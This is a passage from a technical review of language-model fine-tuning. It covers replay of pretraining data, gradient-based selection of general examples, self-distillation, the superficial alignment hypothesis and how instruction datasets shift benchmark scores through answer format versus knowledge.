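Kotha and Liang studied the lower rows of the table and asked whether replay improves the target task itself. In their 150-million-parameter experiments, they pretrained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The target data were 4 million tokens from FineMath (mathematical web pages), StarCoder (program code) or Flan (instructions with responses). In the runs with replay, between 25% and 87.5% of the fine-tuning steps used fresh C4 text. They shortened pretraining to compensate, so every model trained on about 4 billion tokens in total. They also tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for the run without replay. That run could repeat the target text 64 times before overfitting.

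Models this small do no better than chance on benchmarks, so Kotha and Liang measured loss on held-out target text and converted it into "data efficiency". They trained models with a fixed reference recipe on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens, and fitted the curve L(D) = aD^b + c to the losses. Inverting the curve gives the number of target tokens the reference recipe would need to reach a given loss. The data efficiency of replay is this number for the run with replay divided by the number for the run without. If the two losses corresponded to 9 million and 6 million reference tokens, the gain would be 1.5×, and fine-tuning without replay would need about 50% more target data to match it.

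The paper's text reports that the best fraction gives a gain of 1.87× for Flan, 1.49× for FineMath and 1.09× for StarCoder. The caption of the opening figure lists the 1.87× under FineMath, but this is probably an error, because the caption also lists a 2.06× gain under FineMath in a second experiment, where the text gives 2.06× for Flan and 1.85× for FineMath. The largest gain is therefore for instruction following (Flan), the target whose language is closest to web text. The gain for code is small enough to doubt, since it is the best of several fractions and the reference curve is somewhat noisy.

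Fine-tuning ordinarily starts a new learning-rate cycle after pretraining ends. In their second experiment, Kotha and Liang ran both stages as one cycle, with a high learning rate that fell sharply over the last tenth of training. This change alone raised data efficiency by 2.77× for Flan, 6.37× for FineMath and 9.92× for StarCoder, more than replay had in any domain. Adding replay raised it further. But when they moved three quarters of the code data into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Few teams can change how their starting model was pretrained, but they can infer that replay helps most when that model has seen little of the target domain.

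The web-navigation test with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is closer to ordinary practice. Without replay, the model scored 32.86%. Mixing in OpenHermes or UltraChat, two large collections of instructions and conversations, raised the score by up to 4.5%. Kotha and Liang don't say whether this means percentage points, but it probably does, in which case the best score would be about 37.4%.

Practice at navigation probably didn't cause the 4.5% gain, because general instruction data helped more than demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset. Tuning weight decay without replay gained less than 2%. However, the comparison is imperfect because the runs with replay took more training steps and the 4.5% is the best result among several mixtures. Training on the demonstrations alone for the same number of steps would show whether the extra steps contributed.

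The same researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on Basque text. Replaying general web text raised accuracy on Basque commonsense questions by up to 2%. With more Basque text, the improvement in loss shrank, as a regularisation effect should, but the improvement in accuracy persisted.

One of Kotha and Liang's two hypotheses for why replay helps on the target is about optimisation. The loss jumps during the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay may reduce the jump by making the change of data less abrupt, or may allow more steps to recover from it. Such a gain would not strictly be regularisation.

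Kotha and Liang's other hypothesis is overfitting to a small sample. They illustrate it with a linear regression similar to Hao and colleagues'. When there are fewer noisy fine-tuning points than parameters, mixing in pretraining points reduces the error, and a well-chosen ridge penalty reduces it further. But weight decay barely helped in the language models, and they conclude that fine-tuning needs a different kind of regularisation. The weight decay result is weak evidence against overfitting as the cause, because ordinary weight decay, unlike the penalty in their regression, doesn't pull the model toward the pretrained solution. Penalising distance from the starting weights would have tested the hypothesis more closely.

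### Why the two sets of results seem to conflict

Bethune and colleagues found that p had so little effect on the loss on target text that they left it out of their formula for that loss. Kotha and Liang found that replay could help as much as having 87% more target data. Part of the disagreement arises because the first result is measured in loss and the second in equivalent target data. In Bethune and colleagues' formula, the part of the target loss above a fixed floor is proportional to D^(−β), where D is the amount of target text and β is often tiny. Having 1.87 times as much target text would lower this part of the loss by 11% for the mathematics exercises, but by only 3% for Enron emails and 1% for Wikipedia. The formula's average error is 0.89%, so a large gain in data efficiency can be hard to see in a fit to the losses.

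The range of p explains more. A fraction of 5% gives the general loss a weight of 0.05, while Kotha and Liang's smallest fraction, 25%, gives it a weight of 0.33. None of the 1,500 runs used a fraction at which Kotha and Liang reported gains.

Scarcity of target data doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, because Kotha and Liang's 4 million tokens fall inside the range that Bethune and colleagues covered. Bethune and colleagues also saw replay help when data were scarce. With 900,000 tokens of Enron emails, the target loss first fell and then rose as p increased, most clearly in small models. Repeated passes don't explain the difference either, because both teams trained on the target text many times. Both also chose a good stopping point, so neither compared replay with a badly overfitted run. Stopping early leaves less overfitting for a small amount of general data to correct.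 The learning rate may also have played a part. Bethune and colleagues kept it at a thirtieth of its pretraining peak, which probably made any initial jump in loss smaller.

A team that mainly wants to preserve older abilities could start with a fine-tuning mix in which 1 to 5% of the data is similar to what the starting model last trained on. If target examples are few and unlike the model's earlier training data, fractions of 25% or more are also worth trying. The best fraction depended on the domain, the size of the model and the amount of target data, so the team has to choose it using held-out target examples and should report the final score on a different set.

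### Letting general data limit each update

In an ordinary mixture, every general example pulls on the model whether or not it has anything to do with the target. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, use the target examples to decide which general examples count. Their method works with gradients. The gradient of an example is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises its loss fastest, and training moves the model the opposite way. With only a few target examples, their gradient is a noisy guide to the whole task. Hu and colleagues therefore don't follow it directly. At each step they follow the nearest direction that a batch of general examples supports:

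u = the member of U that minimises ‖u − g_target‖²

Here g_target is the gradient of the target examples in the current step, and U is the set of permitted directions. The choice of U determines how strongly the general data restrain the model:

- If U contains every direction, the model trains on the target examples alone. Its updates are right on average but noisy, with an expected squared error of V_target/m, where V_target is the variance of a single target example's gradient and m is the number of target examples per step.
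- If U contains only the average gradient of the general batch, the model trains on general data alone. The expected squared error is the squared distance between the true average gradients of the two kinds of data, plus V_general/n for a batch of n examples. Noise in the target examples has no effect.
- If U contains the averages of all subsets of a given size, the model trains on the general examples that best match the target. Earlier methods of data selection work roughly like this.
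- If each layer of the network may choose its own subset, the model can follow the target more closely, but it also picks up more of the noise. This is the version that Hu and colleagues recommend.

Finding the best subset exactly would take too long. In the fine-tuning experiments, each step drew eight general examples and one target example, and kept the four general examples whose gradients aligned best with the target's. Choosing examples separately for each layer matters because, in a single ranking for the whole model, one early layer's scores were 22 to 38 times larger than those of the next type of layer, and so determined the ranking for every layer.

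Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA on four pairings, each combining a general dataset with 16 examples from a target task. The scores measure word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | Questions about a given passage (TyDi QA) | Questions from memory (NQ-Open) | Questions from memory (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
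| General data alone | 22.4 | 4.9 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| One subset for the whole model | 22.7 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| A subset for each layer | 29.3 | 48.3 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| The 16 target examples alone | 32.8 | 51.1 | 9.3 | 8.7 |

Most of the rise from 4.9 to 48.3 on TyDi QA comes from learning the answer format. Training on the 16 target examples alone (the last row) did at least as well there and better on the summaries. Hu and colleagues point out that the answers to these two tasks come from the text in the prompt, so a handful of examples is enough to teach the expected style. The tasks that test memory are better evidence for regularisation. On these, training on the 16 examples alone did worse than the layer-by-layer method, and on SQuAD it scored only 5.5 when it ran to full length instead of stopping early. But the method beat general data alone by only about a point. None of the four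 rows simply mixes the 16 examples into the general data, so the table doesn't show whether selection does better than plain mixing.

Training on general data alone did about as well as the layer-by-layer method when the data already resembled the target. In a second set of experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on several pools of 32,000 examples, with 32 mathematics problems as the target set. With the Tulu 3 collection, which covers many subjects besides mathematics, the layer-by-layer method raised the score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 57.1 to 60.6. With a pool of reasoning problems, it scored 62.8 on MATH500, compared with 63.6 for ordinary training, and both scored 79.9 on GSM8K.

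Results for the reasoning pool improved with a better target set, made up of 32 problems from the training half of the MATH benchmark with checked solutions from a larger model. The method then reached 65.1 on MATH500 and 81.0 on GSM8K. The MATH500 problems come from the test half of the same benchmark, so part of this gain may be task practice, in which the target set steers the model toward the most similar training problems.

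The method adds little training time. Compared with an ordinary training step, a step with this method took 18 to 20% longer on a 360-million-parameter model but was slightly faster on a 3-billion-parameter one, because it skips part of the computation for the examples it drops.

### Replaying the model's own text

Text that the starting model generates itself acts as a pure pull toward that model, because no other model has a lower average loss on it. If the text x is a random sample from the starting model π, the average loss of the fine-tuned model θ on it is

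E[−log P_θ(x)] = H(π) + KL(π‖θ)

When the general data is sampled from the starting model π, the expected loss on it is H(π) + KL(π‖θ), where θ is the model being fine-tuned. The entropy H(π) doesn't change during fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖θ) measures how much the fine-tuned model's predictions differ from the original ones, and is zero only if they are the same. Training on these samples therefore penalises, on average, changes to the model's predictions.

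The original pretraining data of most models are not public, so Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had a model generate its own replay text. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. For the replay text, they prompted the starting model with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages like those in pretraining data, such as the summary of a medical trial or the beginning of a Python program. They also tried substituting the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. They measured forgetting on MMLU and two other sets of multiple-choice questions.

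An explicit penalty on the KL divergence almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text, but ordinary next-token training on the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without any replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model had to learn an unfamiliar distribution of text on top of the Verilog. Replay from the wrong source can therefore add to the drift it is meant to prevent. Kotha and Liang obtained gains with OpenHermes and UltraChat, which were also substitutes for unavailable data. The two results don't conflict, because Kotha and Liang measured accuracy on the target task, not forgetting.

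Replay can also recover some of the training time it adds. A low learning rate reduces forgetting but needs proportionally more steps. In Marek and colleagues' small models, replay made a high learning rate safe, so they reached the same target loss in less time.

Replay works only if the model has spare capacity for the new material. A model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not improve its Spanish without losing some of its English at any penalty setting the researchers tried, but a model with more spare capacity could. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog test used a billion or more, so we don't know how close today's heavily trained models are to their capacity limit.

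### Who writes the target answers

The source of the responses matters in the target data too. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model that already solved 92.5% of GSM8K. Training on the dataset's solutions lowered its accuracy to 83.09%. Training instead on solutions the model had written itself, keeping only the correct ones, raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.62%. With roughly 1,000 test questions, the rise is only about two standard errors, but the fall is far too large to be chance. The problem was how the dataset's solutions were written. A team that saw only the fall might conclude instead that the model couldn't learn from GSM8K.

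Training a model on its own correct answers changes it very little. If the model answers a question correctly with probability q, discarding its wrong answers gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is exactly −log q. For q = 0.9 this is 0.11, which is very small for a whole answer. A solution by a person or another model may contain dozens of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Fitting that solution means changing all of those predictions, including many that don't affect whether the answer is right.

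The calculation also shows the limit of the approach, since the divergence grows as q falls, reaching 4.6 at q = 0.01, and at q = 0 there are no correct answers to train on. Some newer methods try to get around this by using the reference answer as a hint. In self-distillation fine-tuning, the model answers a prompt on its own, and a copy that has also seen the reference answer supplies the target probabilities for each token. The model therefore trains on text it wrote itself while still receiving information from the reference answer.

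*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. One test used four models fine-tuned to call software tools. Each cell below gives tool-calling accuracy, then the average on five general benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on reference answers | Fine-tuned on its own answers |
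|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 |

Three of the four models kept their general scores better when trained on their own answers. The exception, Qwen3-8B-Base, did better on four of the five benchmarks, but its IFEval score fell from 40.8 to 17.1. Forgetting alone is not enough to judge a method, because the Llama model kept its general average but got worse at the task it was supposed to learn. Averaged over this task and three science tasks, all four models learned less from self-distillation than from ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues argue that early in training, or in an unfamiliar domain, the model's own answers are often wrong, and the copy's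 predictions of how to continue a wrong answer are unreliable.

They therefore returned to the reference answers for the text but kept the copy's probabilities as the training target, so that training no longer treated every alternative wording as equally wrong. On the tool task, this taught every model more than ordinary fine-tuning and left general scores 0.04 to 0.8 points higher.

The effect of self-written answers also depends on the training method. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, comparing two methods that use the model's own answers. One was a form of self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees feedback on the answer and provides token-by-token targets. The other was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards whole answers. Self-distillation brought faster gains at first, raising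 accuracy on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, that accuracy had fallen to 34.4%, and accuracy on tool use had dropped to 9.9%, from 48.9% before any training. When the copy was updated more quickly to match the model, scores collapsed to near zero after the third subject. The model trained with GRPO finished above its starting level in every category. Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the token-by-token targets, which reinforce accidental habits of formatting and phrasing along with useful behaviour. As the copy picks up these habits from the model, it teaches them back more strongly.

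## How instruction data changes the form of answers

Regularisation and replay limit how much fine-tuning damages a model's existing abilities. Fine-tuning can also raise a base model's score by teaching the model to answer in a format the scorer can parse.

### One question, two models

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to work out the total, 72. An instruction-tuned model will typically halve 48, add the two numbers, state the total and stop. A base model may be able to do the same arithmetic, but it learned to continue text, and many texts that contain such a problem don't go on to solve it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models tend instead to repeat the question, invent further questions, add background, or answer unhelpfully.

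Suppose the scorer takes the last number in the text as the answer. Three of the four possible continuations below contain the right total, but only the last is marked correct.

| Continuation | Number the scorer takes |
|---|---|
| A new question about the 30 clips Natalia sold in June | 30 |
| Correct working that reaches 72, then a remark about her 48 friends | 48 |
| Correct working that ends with 72, then a new problem whose answer is 15 | 15 |
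| Correct working that ends with 72, then the marker that ends a text | 72 |

A base model can also lose marks on multiple-choice questions by giving the right answer in the wrong form. An MMLU-style evaluator compares only the probabilities of the four option letters. Suppose the options are A (24), B (48), C (72) and D (96), and the correct answer is 72. The model might give "72" a probability of 80%, the letter A 3% and the letter C 2%. The evaluator then records A and marks the answer wrong, even though the model's preferred continuation was correct.

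If the scorer marks every unreadable answer wrong, the score is the product of two quantities:

score = f × a

The score is the share of answers in a readable form multiplied by the accuracy among those answers. If 60% of a model's readable answers are correct, it scores 30% when half its answers are readable and 58% when 97% are, with no change in its arithmetic.

### Why a few hundred examples are enough

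At each position the model gives every token k a number z_k, and turns these numbers into probabilities with P(k) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j). If c is the token that comes next in the training response, the loss −log P(c) has these slopes:

∂loss/∂z_c = P(c) − 1, and ∂loss/∂z_k = P(k) for every other token k

Training moves against the slopes, so it raises z_c and lowers the rest, most strongly when c was unlikely. If 500 training responses each finish with an end marker, all 500 markers push in the same direction. The token "24" may be right in one response and wrong in the others, so its effects don't add up in the same way. Suppose a base model gives the end marker a probability of 2% after a finished answer. Raising the marker's z by 6 relative to the others multiplies its odds by about 400 and takes the probability to 89%.

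Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, made changes of this kind by hand, without further training. They applied three rules to the base model Llama-2-7B. One raised the probability of stopping as the answer grew longer, another changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and the third penalised tokens that the answer already contained. They compared its answers with those of the same model after instruction tuning on LIMA, using a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons without the rules, 24.4% with all three, and 10.4% with all but the stopping rule.

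The rules contain no information about any question, so this gain can't come from new knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues did adjust the rules using a set of practice prompts. They print three sample answers and consider only one really good, though they add that many other answers were more reasonable.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small training set should be enough to teach those formats. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 selected examples and asked people to compare its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. People preferred its answers more often than those of the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and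 rated them as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve the helpfulness rating that ChatGPT gave its answers. Zhou and colleagues also noticed that the loss on held-out answers rose during training, which is normally a sign of overfitting. The model's own answers improved over the same period, so the improvement can't have come from reduced overfitting.

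Preference ratings are a weak test of the hypothesis's claim about knowledge. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA-7B, a much larger training set also barely changed the MT-Bench score but raised the MMLU score by nearly ten points.

#### Prompting without training

To see what tuning changes, Lin and colleagues had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the base model ranked each token in the answers. The base model ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Many of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However" and "Remember", and the models differed most at the start of an answer.

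These percentages understate the difference, because at every position the base model was continuing text the chat model had already written and never had to begin an answer by itself. Hewitt and colleagues add that a weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and that working out how to change the other 5% can be very complicated.

If a base model already has an ability, a good prompt should bring it out. Lin and colleagues gave base models a general description of a helpful assistant and three solved examples written in an assistant's style. OpenAI models scored the answers out of 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with the description and assistant-style examples. Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of the same model, averaged 4.46. Base Mistral-7B given this prompt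 averaged 4.63, higher than the official instruction-tuned version's 4.44.

The match is less general than these results suggest. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested the same prompt on more base models, using MT-Bench. Only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both from Lin and colleagues' original experiment, kept up with their official tuned versions, and scores on the follow-up questions were much worse. Lin and colleagues also expect that mathematics and coding may still need training.

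#### Training on responses alone, or on one task

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against a version tuned normally, on both instructions and responses. Before any tuning, the base model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than another instruction's response in 80.4% of pairs; after normal tuning, the figure was 77.4%. Pretraining had therefore taught the model much of the link between instructions and responses, and fine-tuning mainly raised the probability of text in the form of an answer. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion by the same method.

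Even the wrong kind of response can teach a base model to answer. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on one narrow task at a time:

| Training task | Win rate against the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| GSM8K word problems | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |

The model trained on word problems gave an ordinary answer when asked how US states got their names. On most prompts, its only obvious oddity was that it ended with four hash signs and a number, as GSM8K solutions do. The model trained on chess replied to almost every prompt with a chess game.

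The models may have already seen instruction data in pretraining, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got similar results.

A base model trained only on target data also learns to answer and to stop. Comparing the mixed fine-tune with that model therefore removes part of the answer-format effect, all of which remains in a comparison with the untuned base model.

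Under the hypothesis, the choice of small dataset can still matter. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a base model on 1,000 GSM8K examples raised its GSM8K performance far more than fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples did. A general chat style is therefore not enough to bring out mathematical ability. The GSM8K examples may not have taught the model new mathematics, though, because they also gave it practice at the task and showed it the exact form of the answers.

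### A guesser that knows the labels

Instruction tuning could also raise scores without teaching a model to follow instructions at all. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this with a 770-million-parameter T5 model from Google and a collection of several hundred tasks, 119 of which they kept for testing. Each prompt normally contained a description of the task and one or two solved examples, and they altered these in two ways:

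- In the simplified version, the description of a classification task was just a list of the permitted labels, and tasks with free-form answers had no description.
- In the misleading version, the solved example in each training prompt had an answer of the right kind that was wrong for its question.

Models trained on simplified descriptions did almost as well on unseen tasks as models trained on full ones. Misleading examples did almost no harm when there were at most 50 training items per task, and a little with 200. But a model without the full description could still work out the task from the solved examples, and a model given a misleading example still had the description. The results show that full instructions are largely redundant in this kind of training, but they don't show that models ignore them.

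On classification tasks, picking a permitted label at random gets 42.6% right. The untuned T5 model got about 13%, and the model tuned on a single item per task got 43%, about the same as guessing. This tuning also raised the share of answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%. Dividing each score by that share gives an accuracy among permitted answers of roughly 47% before tuning and 44% after it, so the whole gain came from the form of the answers. With 200 items per task the score reached 52%, and form alone can't explain the nine points above guessing.

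Kung and Peng also compared two instruction-tuned models on these tasks, first letting them write freely and then restricting them to the permitted labels.

| Model | Answers that are permitted labels | Accuracy, free answers | Accuracy, restricted to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 100% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| T5 tuned on ten items per task | 96.2% | 44.3% | 47.1% |
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0% | 51.3% |

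T0 scores below chance on free answers but is the best of the three models when every answer is readable. Dividing its free-answer score by its share of permitted labels gives 52.7%, close to the 51.3% it reached when every answer was readable, so the product f × a approximates the free-answer score well here.

### Known facts and new facts

Instruction data can contain facts as well as forms, and the two are hard to separate. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, did it by first asking each base model multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law, with solved examples in the prompt. They then built three training sets of equal size for each model and subject:

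- known facts: questions the model had answered correctly, with the correct answers
- new facts: questions it had answered wrongly, with the correct answers
- own errors: the same questions as in the second set, but with the model's own wrong answers

All three training sets also contained the same amount of general instruction data. They teach the same form of answer, so differences in results must come from the content of the answers and the choice of questions.

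Training on facts the model already knew gave the best results almost everywhere. Training on the model's own errors usually beat training on new facts, on average by 5.3 points on questions from the same source, 9.8 on MMLU questions in the same subject and 7.0 on MMLU questions in other subjects. Mistral-7B trained on history scored 67.7% on the related MMLU questions after training on known facts, 50.1% after training on its own errors and 29.4%, slightly above guessing, after training on new facts.

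Ren and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning works by matching questions to knowledge the model already has, and that training on new facts disrupts this. But the model may have done poorly after training on new facts because every correct answer in that training set differs from its first choice, which could have taught it to avoid its first choice in general. Ordinary datasets don't have this property. Mixtures of new facts and the model's own errors often did better than either alone.

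Their further evidence is also mixed. Adding the necessary facts to the prompts in the new-facts set raised the average score from 35.6% to 42.8%. This fits their explanation, but the score could also have risen because the model no longer had to override its first choice. Models whose answers changed less during tuning generally scored higher, but the relationship was not statistically significant for Llama-2-7B. The experiment does show that correct answers in the training data are neither necessary nor sufficient for a better MMLU score.

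### Ten worked solutions

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in mathematics, described in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only ten solutions written by its instruction-tuned version. They also spoiled the solutions in various ways. They averaged accuracy over five benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH500.

| Ten training examples | Average accuracy |
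|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8% |
| Correct worked solutions | 64.0% |
| Worked solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Solutions with the steps out of order | 52.4% |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% |

The gain is a clear case of elicitation, because ten examples can't teach the mathematics in five benchmarks, and examples with wrong answers worked nearly as well as correct ones. Five random sets of ten gave similar scores, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of examples.

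What the paper calls "format imitation" changes more than presentation, because the format here is a complete step-by-step solution, and a model uses the steps it has written to work out the next one. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to give only the final number, its GSM8K score was about a quarter of what it reached when it wrote out the steps. Missing steps probably also explain the 8.3% in the last row. A model can therefore lose most of its score through a change of form while its knowledge stays largely intact. Lin and colleagues cite a LLaMA-13B fine-tune that lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 36.9 to 2.8, and treat the drop as forgetting. But many tasks in that benchmark offer a short list of options, so guessing would score far above 2.8, which suggests that the form of the answers was at least part of the problem.

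The source of the solutions mattered too. On a slightly different set of six benchmarks, the base model scored 34.5%. Ten solutions from its own instruction-tuned version raised this to 57.3%, while ten from the much stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lowered it to 31.2%. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that a model loses less when it trains on solutions like its own.

Other starting models gained less from the same ten examples. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 42.4% to 53.0%, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.6% to 11.2%, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model stayed at 59.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that weak models cannot use the format and strong ones have already learned it. The explanation for weak models is doubtful for Llama. Alajrami and colleagues measured 55.8% on GSM8K for the same base model, but in Yang and colleagues' test its score rose only from 5.5% to 17.3%, so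 most of its ability must have stayed hidden there even after tuning.

They also found that going from ten solutions per source to 2,500 brought no further gain, and took this as a sign that more data of this kind doesn't teach reasoning. But the model that wrote all the solutions averaged only 66.8% on the four benchmarks in that test, and the model tuned on ten per source already averaged 65.3%, so there was little room to improve by imitation. Harder problems or a better-matched teacher might have shown a further gain.

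### When the form is what the benchmark measures

Following instructions is an ability, and IFEval measures it. If a prompt asks for at least 300 words without commas, a model that complies has done something the untuned model may fail to do, even if tuning changed few token probabilities. A change in the form of answers can therefore be a real improvement in the ability IFEval measures. MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, and the option letters only record the answer. A model that learns to put its probability on the letter C instead of the words of option C gets a higher MMLU score without gaining knowledge. GSM8K falls between the two, because writing out the steps improves the calculation, while putting the total in the right place only makes the answer easier to score.

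A model's IFEval score can rise without the model getting better at following instructions. For example, a fine-tune that makes all answers longer will satisfy more minimum word counts by accident. One way to tell is to change the instruction and see whether the answer changes with it. Kung and Peng did something close to this with Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on the Alpaca data. When they simplified the task descriptions, its score for free-form answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so it had been using the descriptions. By contrast, Hewitt and colleagues' model trained on word problems answers general questions well enough, but it tends to end its answers with hash signs, which would break any instruction to end with a particular phrase.

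### Evidence from newer models

Lin, Hewitt, Kung and Peng, and Ren all experimented on models released in 2024 or earlier. Yang and colleagues published in 2025 but also used models from 2024, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

The claim that adaptation takes little information has the best support on newer models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, both from 2025. About 151 kilobytes of added instructions, data or weights was enough for strong results on some tasks. Getting the best results from a base model could take megabytes or even gigabytes, but far less was needed after post-training. This is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training makes only superficial changes.

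The pattern of small changes near the output also appears in more recent models. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The last layers changed most and the middle ones stayed nearly the same. Yet training only the middle layers of OLMo 2 7B gave a GSM8K score of 37.5%, against about 28% for ordinary LoRA. How much a layer changes is therefore a poor guide to how much training that layer helps the model solve problems.

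Two papers describe models imitating the form of answers in reasoning tasks. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that fine-tuning quickly added 5.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but only 3.3% on MIMIC, the benchmark it was mainly meant to improve. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added 9.8% on MIMIC. The paper attributes the ARC gain to the answer format. The difference in gains is suggestive, but an early gain in training may also reflect an easier benchmark. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) tests the content more directly by asking models whether Pythagoras's theorem applies to triangles with different angles. Some questions mention a "right angle" when the triangle has none, so a model that reacts to the phrase instead of checking the angle gives the wrong answer.

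Repeating the older experiments would be harder today because developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining. A base model trained on such data may answer and stop correctly before fine-tuning, so learning the format would help it less.

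## What different instruction datasets do to benchmark scores

Instruction datasets differ greatly in how they affect benchmark scores, and some lower them. Researchers can test this by training a separate copy of the same model on each dataset and scoring every copy on the same benchmarks. The differences suggest that fine-tuning does more than teach a model how to present its answers. If that were all it did, any dataset of clear, complete answers would raise scores by about the same amount.

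### Twelve datasets on one base model

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of instruction datasets, fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-13B on each of 12 datasets and on two mixtures. Some of the datasets, such as SuperNI, CoT and Flan V2, are older language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions. People wrote Dolly and Open Assistant from scratch, language models wrote Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, and ShareGPT consists of users' conversations with chatbots. The tests covered knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard), questions in 11 languages about a given passage (TyDi QA), writing short programs (HumanEval) and open-ended answers (AlpacaEval).

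| Training data | Average response, in tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDi QA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| SuperNI | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| CoT | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
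| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | – | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

No dataset was best on all six tests, and five of the 12 came first on at least one. The mixture had the best average but led on only two tests. It contained more than twice as many examples as any single dataset, so its average doesn't show that variety alone helps.

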